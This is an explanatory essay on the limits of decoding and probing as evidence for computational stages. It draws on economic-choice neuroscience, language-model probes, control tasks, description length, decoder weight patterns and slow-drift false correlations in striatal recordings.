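# What decoding can show about computational stages in brains and neural networks

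## What a claim about computational stages says, and what decoding measures

Economic choice is choice guided by subjective preference, as when a monkey picks between two drops of grape juice and four of water, or a person picks between a sure payment and a lottery ticket. The options usually differ in several respects at once, such as amount, probability, flavour or delay, so the chooser has to weigh these differences against each other. Economists describe such behaviour by giving each option a number, its utility or subjective value, and assuming that people take the option with the highest number. Traditionally, they meant only that people choose as if they were comparing such numbers, without claiming that the numbers exist in the head.

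Many neuroscientists now take the description literally. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (Piantadosi and Hayden, 2015) describes the two-stage model, in which the brain first computes a value for each option on a common scale, then compares only those values before acting. Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, seem to fit this account. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* lists three groups of neurons there: cells that track offer value (the subjective worth of one available option, whether or not the animal takes it), cells that track chosen value (the worth of the option it takes), and cells that track the identity of the chosen good.

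A computational stage is a step that produces an internal variable from which a later step computes something else, and that one can alter separately from that later step. To call valuation a stage on the way to choice is therefore to assert four things:

1. The variable is present in the system.
2. It is present before the next variable.
3. The system computes the next variable from it.
4. One can alter either step and leave the other intact.

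The last condition, that each stage can change without the other, is easy to overlook. Hunger might raise the value of a food without changing how the brain compares values, and fatigue might make the comparison erratic without changing the values themselves. If any change to either valuation or comparison also changed the other, it would be hard to justify calling them two stages rather than one process. Decoding bears most directly on the condition of presence, and also on order when a researcher repeats it across moments or layers. The other two conditions concern what would happen if someone interfered with the system.

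### How a decoder works

A decoder is a statistical model that a researcher trains to predict a variable from recorded activity. People who study neural networks usually call it a probe. In a brain, "activity" may mean the number of spikes each neuron fires in a short window, or the blood-oxygen signal in each voxel (a small cube of tissue) of a functional MRI scan. In an artificial neural network, it means the activations, the numbers that the network's units take on as it processes an input. The units sit in layers, and each layer computes its numbers from those of earlier layers. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also have a residual stream, a vector to which each layer adds its output. Because layers add to this vector rather than replacing it, information from an early layer can reach late layers that don't use it.

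Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain the procedure with an imaginary experiment. Volunteers in a scanner look at striped patterns in two orientations over many trials. The researcher selects a set of N voxels, so that each trial becomes a point in an N-dimensional space, and then looks for a flat boundary that separates the trials of one orientation from those of the other. The researcher uses part of the data to place the boundary and the rest to test it, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. If average accuracy on the test trials is reliably better than chance, the two orientations are decodable.

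With a graded variable such as value, the decoder is typically a linear regression:

predicted value = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where each x is the activity of one neuron, voxel or unit, and the researcher fits the weights b to the training trials. The usual score is R², the share of the variable's variance that the predictions account for. On data that the decoder was not trained on, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means that the decoder does no better than guessing the average every time.

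Researchers who decode subjective value supply both the decoder's target and its weights. They can't observe subjective value directly, so they fit a value function to the subject's choices and train the decoder on that function's output. Training selects weights that predict this output well, but it doesn't test whether any later part of the brain or network combines the same signals in the same way.

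### Three causal graphs behind one decoding result

Suppose that activity in some region predicts the value of the options, and that it also predicts which option the subject takes. According to a principle due to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, two variables that depend on each other statistically do so because one causes the other or because they share a cause. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out what this implies for decoding. For value and choice there are three basic possibilities:

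| Causal graph | In words |
|---|---|
| offer → value signal → choice | Value causes choice |
| value signal ← offer → choice | The offer causes both |
| offer → choice → value signal | Choice causes the value signal |

The stage account requires that value cause choice. But a large offer might equally excite a region that governs arousal, while a separate pathway determines the choice. Activity in the arousal region would then track value and predict choice without contributing to it. Or the brain might choose an option first and represent its value afterwards, perhaps to compare it with the outcome.

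Recording before the subject moves does not rule out that last possibility, because the internal commitment comes before the movement. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* describes a similar case in motor control. The somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and body position, could receive information about a movement before the movement begins, because the motor cortex sends it a copy of the command.

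The three graphs differ in the effect of an intervention. In the framework that Weichwald and colleagues use, X causes Y if setting X from outside changes the probabilities of Y. Increasing the value signal would shift choices if value causes choice, but would not affect them in the other two graphs. Most experiments randomise the offers, which establishes that activity that varies with the offer is an effect of the offer. This is of limited help in telling the graphs apart, because it is true in all three.

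The decoder's weights are also an unreliable guide to cause. Suppose a value signal causes a comparison signal, which causes the choice, and a researcher records both signals. The value signal adds nothing to a prediction of choice that already uses the comparison signal, so an ideal decoder can give it zero weight even though it is a cause of the choice. A signal unrelated to the decoded variable can also get a large weight, because it helps subtract noise from a signal that is related. Weichwald and colleagues conclude that a feature's relevance to a decoder doesn't by itself show whether the feature is a cause.

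### Why decodability concerns format

There is also a general limit on what a later layer can contain. Let Z be the variable of interest, S the input, and L a later layer that the system computes from S. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that

I(Z; L) ≤ I(Z; S)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can preserve information about Z or lose it, and cannot add any. Whatever a probe extracts from the tenth layer of a language model was therefore already in the prompt. (For a brain, "input" has to include the subject's own condition, such as hunger and memory, since a picture of a food does not by itself fix what the food is worth to this animal today.)

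*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the vectors a language model such as BERT produces for a sentence hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. Probing therefore has little point if its purpose is to measure how much information a layer holds. The same problem arises in decoding from brains. A powerful enough decoder might classify images from retinal recordings, but nobody would conclude that the retina recognises objects.

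Processing does, however, change the format of information. For example, expected value is the product of an amount and a probability. Suppose both vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A linear decoder given only the raw amount and probability predicts their product with an R² of 6/7, or about 0.86. If a later layer multiplies the two, a linear decoder at that layer reaches an R² of 1. The later layer holds no new information, but a weighted sum is now enough to extract the product. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) formalizes this idea by measuring the information that a learner with limited data could use. The data processing inequality does not hold for that measure, so processing can make a variable more available.

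So a rise in linear decodability from one layer to the next suggests that the system has put the variable into a form that a single weighted sum can extract. This inference needs some care, because a decoder may succeed whenever there is a systematic mapping between the code researchers assume and the code the system uses. For example, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features.

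### Two systems with the same choices

A small example shows how much these limits matter for stages. Each of two options has an amount a and a probability p, measured on scales with equal spread. System A values each option, then compares:

V₁ = w₁a₁ + w₂p₁  
V₂ = w₁a₂ + w₂p₂  
choose option 1 if V₁ > V₂

System B never puts one option's attributes together. It compares the options attribute by attribute and adds up the differences, using the same weights:

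choose option 1 if w₁(a₁ − a₂) + w₂(p₁ − p₂) > 0

The sum in the last line equals V₁ − V₂, so A and B make identical choices for every pair of options, and no amount of choice data can distinguish them.

The idea goes back to Tversky (1969), who in *Intransitivity of Preferences* called A's strategy "horizontal" and B's "vertical". He noted that the two models predict the same choices when the differences enter linearly, even though the processing may differ. When the differences enter nonlinearly, behaviour can reveal the vertical strategy. Tversky offered people gambles that ran in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Six of his eight subjects preferred the higher payoff between neighbouring gambles and the better odds between distant ones, so their preferences ran in a circle. He had selected all eight in advance for this tendency. Apart from random error,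 a system that gives each option one fixed value cannot produce circular preferences. But consistent preferences do not rule out B, because they fit A and the linear version of B equally well.

If we treat the two values as A's middle layer and the two differences as B's, a decoder can read V₁ directly from A's layer, with an R² of 1. B's layer doesn't contain enough information to determine V₁. For example, with both weights set to 1 and probabilities in tenths, V₁ is 11 in a trial that offers (amount 6, probability 5) against (8, 2), and 6 in a trial that offers (2, 4) against (4, 1), but B's layer holds −2 and 3 in both trials.

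We can calculate the loss by assuming that all four attributes are independent with variance σ². The variance of V₁ is then (w₁² + w₂²)σ². The best linear guess at a₁ is half of a₁ − a₂, plus a constant, because a₁ and a₂ contribute equally to the variance of their difference. The same applies to p₁. The resulting guess at V₁ is ½w₁(a₁ − a₂) + ½w₂(p₁ − p₂), plus a constant. Its variance is ½(w₁² + w₂²)σ², half the variance of V₁, so R² is 0.5 whatever the weights.

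If B carries its inputs forward alongside the differences, as a transformer can in its residual stream, the decoder can weight a₁ and p₁ by w₁ and w₂ and recover V₁ perfectly, even though B never computes a value.

| Variable to decode | R² in A | R² in B | R² in B with inputs carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| V₁ − V₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₁ − a₂ (if w₁ = w₂) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

If A also carries its inputs forward, every score in its column becomes 1, and a linear decoder of these variables cannot distinguish the systems. An experimenter who could intervene on the systems directly could still raise V₁ in A, whereas B has no V₁ to raise. The 0.5 is also less informative than it looks, because real recordings are noisy, and a version of A whose value signal contains as much noise as signal would also score 0.5.

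Piantadosi and Hayden showed that it makes little difference if people multiply amounts by probabilities, which is more plausible than adding them. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so a system can compare log amounts and log probabilities separately and still choose by expected value. They also found a simpler rule that does the same job. It finds which attribute differs more between the options, relative to that attribute's average, and picks the option that is better on that attribute. Between a 50% chance of 6 and a 30% chance of 8, probability differs more, so the rule picks the 50% chance, which also has the higher expected value (3.0 against 2.4). When they simulated many such choices, the quantity the rule compares at its last step correlated at 0.83 with the difference in expected value. A neuroscientist who recorded that quantity could easily mistake it for a value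 signal.

Padoa-Schioppa (2015) replied in a commentary that *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice* overstated its case. Much of the evidence for value signals comes from choices between different goods, such as apple juice and orange juice. Apple flavour is neither larger nor smaller than orange flavour, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, and the only way to compare them is to compute what each is worth. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015) answered in their *Response* that a system could look up a number for each flavour and use those numbers instead, and they accepted that their argument fails where no such intermediate number exists. But a number that ranks flavours by preference is already a kind of valuation, if only of one attribute. The rival to the stage account is therefore less value-free for different goods than for gambles, though it still never assigns a value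 to a whole option. The equivalence also holds only for choices between two options, and Piantadosi and Hayden themselves doubt that people rely on their particular rule.

### The decoder's dictum

Researchers nonetheless often infer what the brain represents directly from decoding. Ritchie and colleagues call the principle behind this inference the decoder's dictum: if one can decode information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. In their sense, a pattern represents information only if it plays a role in the system because of the information it carries. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) likewise require that a representation serve to convey its information to downstream regions.

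There is a reasonable argument for the dictum. If a population of neurons encodes something for later use, the rest of the brain must be able to decode it, and a weighted sum is a plausible model of what a receiving neuron does. A linear decoder might therefore stand in for the brain's own readout, the processing that takes information from a site and uses it. On this view, the brain can extract whatever the linear decoder can.

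Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reject the last step. They call linear decoders "informationally greedy" because these decoders exploit any difference between conditions, including differences that the brain ignores. Their best evidence comes from visual areas that physiologists already understand well. Decoders can tell the orientation of stripes from scans of the primary visual cortex, even though a typical voxel is too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that code for orientation. Researchers still disagree about what the decoders pick up. One study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from the area that specialises in motion. Decoding can also miss information that is present. In macaques, researchers could not decode which face the animal saw from scans of the anterior face patches, although single neurons there encode it strongly.

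Weiskopf argues in *What Decoding Can't Do* that the mistake comes from confusing two kinds of inference, predictive and functional. Activity can reliably indicate that a cognitive process is under way, as a biomarker indicates disease, without being part of the mechanism that carries out the process. Good decoding supports the claim that the activity predicts the process, but researchers then claim that the activity helps carry it out. Weiskopf cites a study that decoded reinforcement (whether an action had been rewarded) from 30% of all voxels, spread over nearly every major division of the brain. It would be odd to conclude that the function of all that tissue is to process reinforcement.

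Ritchie and colleagues propose tying decoding to behaviour, because behaviour depends on how the brain uses its own signals. They ask for a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the structure of the activity, not just a correlation between the two, because a region may carry information that merely accompanies the information the brain uses. In studies of object recognition, for instance, people responded faster when the activity on a trial lay further from the decoder's boundary between two categories, as a standard theory of perceptual decisions predicts.

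This helps with claims about representation, but less with claims about stages. Suppose that Systems A and B both respond more slowly when the two options are close in value. Both compute V₁ − V₂ just before they choose, so a decoder for that difference would predict response times equally well in both. From the repaired inference, we could correctly conclude that both systems represent the difference in value, but not whether either had valued the options one at a time.

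## Checking that the decoder does not do the computing itself

A decoder that finds a variable in recorded activity may have computed the variable itself. If the activity contains the information needed to compute the variable, a flexible enough decoder can learn to do so. The output of a later stage then appears to be present at an earlier one.

Suppose a monkey chooses between apple juice and orange juice, with one on each side of a screen. An early brain region contains two neurons. One signals whether the apple juice is on the right (a), and the other signals whether the monkey wants the orange juice (b). A later region works out which way to reach:

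| Apple juice on the right (a) | Monkey wants orange (b) | Reach right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The monkey reaches right when exactly one of a and b is 1, a function called exclusive-or, or XOR. If the four cases are equally common, the direction of the reach is uncorrelated with either neuron, and a linear regression on the early region has an R² of 0. But a decoder with a hidden layer of two units can do this:

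h₁ = max(0, a + b)  
h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)  
prediction = h₁ − 2h₂

The predictions are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so R² is 1, although nothing in the early region combines a with b. Testing on new trials doesn't expose the problem, because the rule the decoder learned holds on them too.

### What a linear decoder rules out

The common precaution is to restrict the decoder to a weighted sum of its inputs, which a downstream neuron could plausibly compute too. Such a decoder cannot compute the XOR of two bits a and b from a and b alone, because no weighted sum of them equals their XOR.

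Even so, a linear decoder can score above chance on an XOR that the system has not computed. If it predicts "right" whenever a or b is 1, it gets three of the four cases correct, or 75%, where guessing gets 50%. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that linear probes could read XORs from the language model LLaMA-2-13B even when those XORs had no evident use. One commenter tried something similar on another model, with a name (Alice or Bob) and the sentiment of an Amazon review as the two features. Probes for each feature scored above 90%, but probes for the XOR reached at most that same 75%. Another commenter suggested that a model might compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present. That would leave a trace of the XOR for a linear probe to find, even if the model never computed the XOR for any purpose.

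Linear decoders can also be too strict. Each transformer layer normally contains a small network with a hidden layer, which could compute the reach direction from a and b in one step. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies with strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. A linear decoder may miss such concepts even if the next layer can easily use them.

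Restricting the decoder to linear functions works well to keep it from computing XOR itself but does almost nothing to keep it from adding, which is the bigger worry for research on value. A linear decoder did the addition itself when it recovered V₁ from the inputs that System B carried forward.

A linear decoder can also memorise. Suppose an experiment uses ten foods and records a hundred neurons. If the ten average patterns of activity are linearly independent, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity can reproduce any ten numbers assigned to the foods, including their values.

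### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a decoder can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. The tags say nothing about grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined

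selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

and found large differences between probes that looked equally good:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe scored 0.1 points higher, but it also had a much greater capacity to memorise. Using a smaller hidden layer helped limit memorisation, while dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, did not reliably do so.

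The same idea works for value. A researcher can shuffle the values among the ten foods, keep each food's false value fixed across trials, and train the decoder again. If the false values are as decodable as the real ones, the decoder only needed information about which food was on offer. Testing on foods that were absent from training is stricter, because no decoder can predict a random value for a new food.

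Selectivity also depends on the representation being probed. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, mainly because word identity was harder to extract there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% on random tags. This made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. A random tag depends on the word, and the model encodes the word, so success on the control task partly reflects the representation.

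### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. They imagined that Alice and Bob both have the network's activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can shorten the message by using a good probe's predictions to compress the labels, but Bob needs the probe too.

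One way to count the bits, the variational code, charges for the probe directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term is the code length for the probe. It measures how far the distribution of the probe's trained weights, β, differs from a distribution α that Alice and Bob agreed on in advance. The second term is the code length for the labels y given the activations x, averaged over β.

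The online code charges for the probe indirectly. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels uncompressed. Both of them train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

Here K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code.

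At ELMo's bottom layer, which represents words without their context, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones. Judged by accuracy, the layer represents random tags better than parts of speech. The variational code was shorter for the real tags, as it should be, at 163 kilobits compared with 267 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight and codelength in none.

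In the juice example, a decoder needs a hidden layer and enough trials to learn XOR from the early region, but it needs only a single weight to read XOR from the later one. Codelength can therefore distinguish the regions even when accuracy is perfect in both. No particular codelength shows that the system did the computing, though, so the measure works best for comparisons. It is also of little help with addition, because a sum of two attributes is only slightly harder to learn than a single signal.

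### Untrained networks and raw inputs

Another check is to run the same decoder on a network with random weights:

gain from training = score on the trained network − score on the untrained network

Probes can score almost as well on untrained networks as on trained ones. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. Selectivity differed more, at 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. Voita and Titov also found a clearer difference in codelength than in accuracy. For parts of speech at the first layer, accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the online codelength was 192 kilobits with trained weights and 294 with random ones.

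Random weights help because a wide layer of random nonlinear units mixes its inputs in many ways, and a linear decoder can use whichever mixtures are informative. In the juice example, such a layer would typically make the reach direction linearly decodable, even though nobody trained it to work out where to reach.

There is no untrained copy of a monkey's brain, so neuroscientists have to rely more on comparing the recording with the raw input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* gives a formula for this comparison:

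G = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

T is the variable, R is the representation, and c(R) is a simplified version of R, such as the identity of the word alone. H is the uncertainty that remains about T, so G is the number of bits that R adds. For parts of speech, the multilingual version of BERT improved on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, in only five of eleven languages. In English it added 0.16 bits. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, it added 0.55 bits in English, or about 12%. The true G cannot be negative, but some estimates were, because the probes had limited data. Conditional probing instead trains one decoder on the baseline and the representation together and compares it with a decoder given only the baseline. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as a follow-up to control tasks.

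For option value, the natural baseline is a decoder of the same form that receives the amounts, probabilities and flavours on offer. (For a language model, it could receive vectors from a separate text encoder.) When value is the product of amount and probability, as in the earlier example, a linear decoder reaches an R² of 0.86 from the attributes alone, so an R² of 0.9 from neurons would improve on the baseline only slightly. If value is a weighted sum of the attributes, the baseline is perfect, so decoding value from the recording gives no reason to think that the system has computed the sum.

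### The case for the most powerful decoder

Pimentel and colleagues, who wrote *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They took the purpose of probing to be estimating I(T; R), the mutual information between variable and representation. Any probe q gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

where H_q is the probe's cross-entropy, its average cost in bits per label. A better probe makes the bound tighter, so one should use the best probe available, however complex. On this view, asking whether the representation encodes a property or the probe learned it is a "false dichotomy", since a probe can only learn to extract information that is there. They also objected to penalising memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. The ideal solution to a control task, they pointed out, is just a lookup table.

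I think of the two sides as answering different questions.

The argument for powerful probes is correct when the goal is to measure how much information a representation holds. Hewitt and Liang instead asked how much of a probe's success came from the probe itself, and Voita and Titov asked how easily a probe could extract the property. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that ease of extraction matters and urged future work to define it rigorously.

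Claims about computational stages depend on how easily a variable can be decoded at each stage. An earlier stage nearly always contains the information needed to compute a later variable, so a powerful decoder will tend to find the variable at both. Powerful decoders are more useful when they fail. If a flexible decoder with plenty of data can't predict the direction of a reach from a brain region's activity, that is better evidence that the information is absent than a linear decoder's failure would be.

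Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible mapping can also undermine experiments that intervene on a network. They studied methods that match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm, then test whether swapping those states changes the output as the algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complex mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such a mapping achieved a perfect score on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

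### Probing in 2025 and 2026

These arguments from 2019 and 2020 have mostly become routine checks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to report control tasks, compare against random representations, and use the simplest probe that works. It suggests using description length to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, it recommends caution, because the property may be computable from the representation without being encoded in it.

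Researchers have mainly changed what they randomise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* kept word identity intact because a probe could use it as a shortcut, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses the control in that form. Other studies build the control around a different shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. To control for this, the study shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

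*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies the same principle to categories of words. It shuffles labels among words matched for features such as frequency and length, and trains a probe on those features alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with shuffled labels, simple word features, and a random projection of the activations to 64 dimensions. The projection keeps some of the original information, so it shows the effect of compression and is not a chance baseline.

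The cleanest results come from small networks trained on tasks with known intermediate states. One such task in *Refit the Probe* (2026) is parity, which extends XOR to a whole string of bits. Probes read the parity with at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes, trained on label sequences shuffled between strings, stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. The probes' own capacity therefore cannot explain their success.

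### What a decoder's weights show

Suppose a decoder passes these checks. It is tempting to look at its weights to see which neurons or voxels carry the variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why this can fail with just two recording channels. Let s be the signal of interest and d an unrelated disturbance, such as a heartbeat:

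x₁ = s + d  
x₂ = d

The decoder recovers s exactly by computing x₁ − x₂, so its weights are 1 and −1. The second channel contains only noise, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as the first's. In another of their examples, the best decoder gave a channel with no information about the condition twice the weight of the informative one. Using both channels raised the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

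To find where the signal lies, they convert the weights into an activation pattern, which describes how strongly the decoded signal appears in each channel. For a decoder with a single output, the formula is

pattern = Σₓw / var(ŝ)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels, w is the weight vector and ŝ is the decoder's output. In the two-channel example, with s and d independent, the calculation is:

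first channel: [(var(s) + var(d)) − var(d)] / var(s) = 1  
second channel: [var(d) − var(d)] / var(s) = 0

The pattern correctly places the signal in the first channel only.

The same problem affects claims about timing. Suppose a decoder receives activity from before and after an option appears. It may give the earlier activity a large weight in order to subtract a slowly varying baseline. Someone who read the weights as a timeline would wrongly conclude that the brain represented the option before it appeared. The activation pattern avoids this mistake, but it still shows only where the decoded signal appears, not whether anything uses it.

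### Predicting activity from variables

One can also reverse the direction and predict activity from variables. Neuroscientists have long done this, and Shen and colleagues apply it to language and speech models under the name "encoding probe". They fit a regularised linear regression that predicts a model's activations from several sets of features at once, such as speaker identity, speech sounds and grammar. They then leave out one set, refit, and measure the increase in unexplained variance:

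unexplained variance = 1 − R²  
contribution of a set = unexplained variance without it − unexplained variance with all sets

Measuring how much of the variance in activations each variable explains puts different variables on a common scale, which decoding accuracy does not. In the speech model wav2vec2, decoders identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer, but speech sounds explained more of the variance than speaker identity did. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to identify speakers, decoders could still identify speech sounds from its top layers, even though those sounds explained almost none of the variance there.

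The method also helps separate correlated features. Grammatical categories are easy to guess from words, so a decoder for grammar may be detecting the words instead. When Shen and colleagues left out grammar but kept word vectors, unexplained variance rose in both BERT and the speech models, so grammar accounted for some of the activity that their word vectors did not.

To test for value, a researcher could predict neural activity from amount, probability and their product, then leave out the product. If that leaves more variance unexplained, the activity reflects some combination of amount and probability beyond a weighted sum. But if value is itself a weighted sum, leaving it out changes nothing, because amount and probability already account for it. The results also depend on which features the researcher includes and how detailed their descriptions are. And a variable that explains little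 variance may still matter, because a later stage can use a weak signal and ignore a strong one.

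## Ruling out slow drift and correlated variables

Even a simple decoder that does no computing of its own can give misleading results. The recorded activity may match a variable by chance because both change slowly over the experiment. The activity may also track a different variable that tends to rise and fall with the one under study.

Both problems have affected research on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps animals learn which actions bring rewards. Many studies had reported that neurons there encode action value, the reward an animal expects from a particular action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) reviewed these studies and concluded that none had ruled out both problems.

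### How researchers look for action values

In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions. Each action pays off with some probability, and the probabilities change every few dozen trials. Researchers can't observe what the animal expects, so they infer it from the animal's choices with a model called Q-learning. After each trial t, the model updates the value of the action i that the animal chose:

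Qᵢ(t + 1) = Qᵢ(t) + α[R(t) − Qᵢ(t)]

R(t) is 1 if the animal got a reward and 0 if it didn't, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, a reward raises a value of 0.5 to 0.55. The value of the other action stays the same. A second equation, the softmax rule, turns the two values into a probability of choice:

Pr(action 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[Q₁(t) − Q₂(t)]))

The animal picks the better action more consistently when β is larger. With β = 2.5 and action values of 0.9 and 0.5, it picks the better one 73% of the time.

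Researchers find the α and β that best fit the animal's choices, calculate Q₁ and Q₂ for every trial, and fit a regression to each neuron:

spike count(t) = b₀ + b₁Q₁(t) + b₂Q₂(t) + error

Researchers usually call a cell an action-value neuron if exactly one of b₁ and b₂ is significant, meaning its t-value (the coefficient divided by its standard error) is above 2 or below −2. Several prominent studies used similar methods and found that 10% to 40% of striatal neurons qualified, depending on the threshold. Slow drift causes the same problem for this regression, which predicts activity from values, as it does for a decoder, which predicts values from activity.

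### Why slow drift produces false correlations

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein first simulated neurons that encoded one of the two values. The standard test identified only 42% of them, mostly because spike counts are noisy. They then simulated neurons with no connection to the task, whose firing rates took a small random step up or down after each trial. The test labelled 42% of these as action-value neurons too, although chance alone should have produced just under 10%.

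The threshold of ±2 assumes that every trial is a fresh piece of evidence. When both series change slowly, neighbouring trials largely repeat each other. Suppose that two unrelated series each keep a fraction of their deviation from the average from one trial to the next, ρ₁ for the first and ρ₂ for the second. Over n trials, the variance of the correlation r between them is roughly

var(r) ≈ (1/n) × (1 + ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 − ρ₁ρ₂)

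If both fractions are 0.9, the second factor is about 9.5. A session of 174 trials, the average in these simulations, then has the statistical weight of about 18 independent trials. The t-values spread three times as widely as they should, and about half of them fall beyond ±2. If either fraction is 0, the factor is 1 and the test works properly, so the problem arises only when both series drift.

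In learning experiments, values usually change gradually because learning is gradual, and firing rates change as animals get tired, bored or full. Recording equipment also adds drift. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of an electrode that slips and loses a neuron after 100 trials. If rewards or stimuli happened to favour the left during those trials, the neuron will seem to encode "left".

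The activity of real neurons drifts enough to cause false positives. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein took recordings from two unrelated experiments and matched them at random with the simulated action values. The standard test classified 36% of cells in a monkey's motor cortex and 23% in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as "action-value neurons". It did the same for 43% of cells in rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum, again using values from simulated sessions rather than the rats' own.

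*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) makes the same point with about 40,000 neurons from 58 mice. The firing rates of about 70% of them correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording. After a strict correction for the number of neurons tested, 35% were still significantly correlated, because that correction does not account for drift. The share fell sharply when Meijer filtered out the slow trends in the price.

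### Why more trials do not help

Running a longer experiment doesn't reduce the share of false positives caused by slow drift, because the threshold for a significant correlation also falls as trials accumulate. The threshold is about 2/√n, or 0.2 for 100 trials and 0.03 for 5,000. If the drift stays within fixed bounds, accidental correlations shrink at the same rate, so the share of false positives stays the same. If the drift is a random walk, which can wander arbitrarily far, accidental correlations don't shrink and false positives become more common. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein lengthened their simulated experiment from four blocks of trials to eight, the share of misclassified neurons did not fall.

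More flexible statistics don't help either. Distance correlation can detect nonlinear relationships and is zero only for independent variables. But in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, Zhu and Xie (2026) proved that for two independent random walks it does not shrink towards zero as the walks get longer. In their simulations it averaged 0.51 after 50 steps and 0.50 after 5,000. When they analysed the individual steps instead of the accumulated walks, the average fell from 0.24 to 0.03.

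Cross-validation, the usual safeguard for decoders, does not rule out slow drift if the test trials are interspersed with the training trials. If an animal's neurons fire less as it tires, and the left option is better in the first half of the session and the right option in the second, a decoder can learn that high firing means "left is better". This rule will also work on test trials drawn at random from the same session. If the better side alternates several times, the researcher can train on the early blocks of trials and test on the late ones, where the rule fails because firing is low whichever side is better.

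### Tests that preserve the drift

Repeating the analysis on shuffled trials is not a reliable way to estimate what chance would produce, because shuffling removes the drift and makes the real data look exceptional by comparison. When Zhu and Xie applied a shuffling test to independent random walks, it falsely indicated a relationship in 94% of simulations with 100 steps and in every simulation with 500 or 2,000.

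A valid test has to compare the real result with results from substitute data that drift as much as the real data. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed session permutation, which repeats each neuron's regression with action values from many other sessions. Those values drift in a similar way, but the neuron cannot have been tracking them. A neuron counts as tracking action value only if its t-value for its own session is extreme compared with its t-values for the others.

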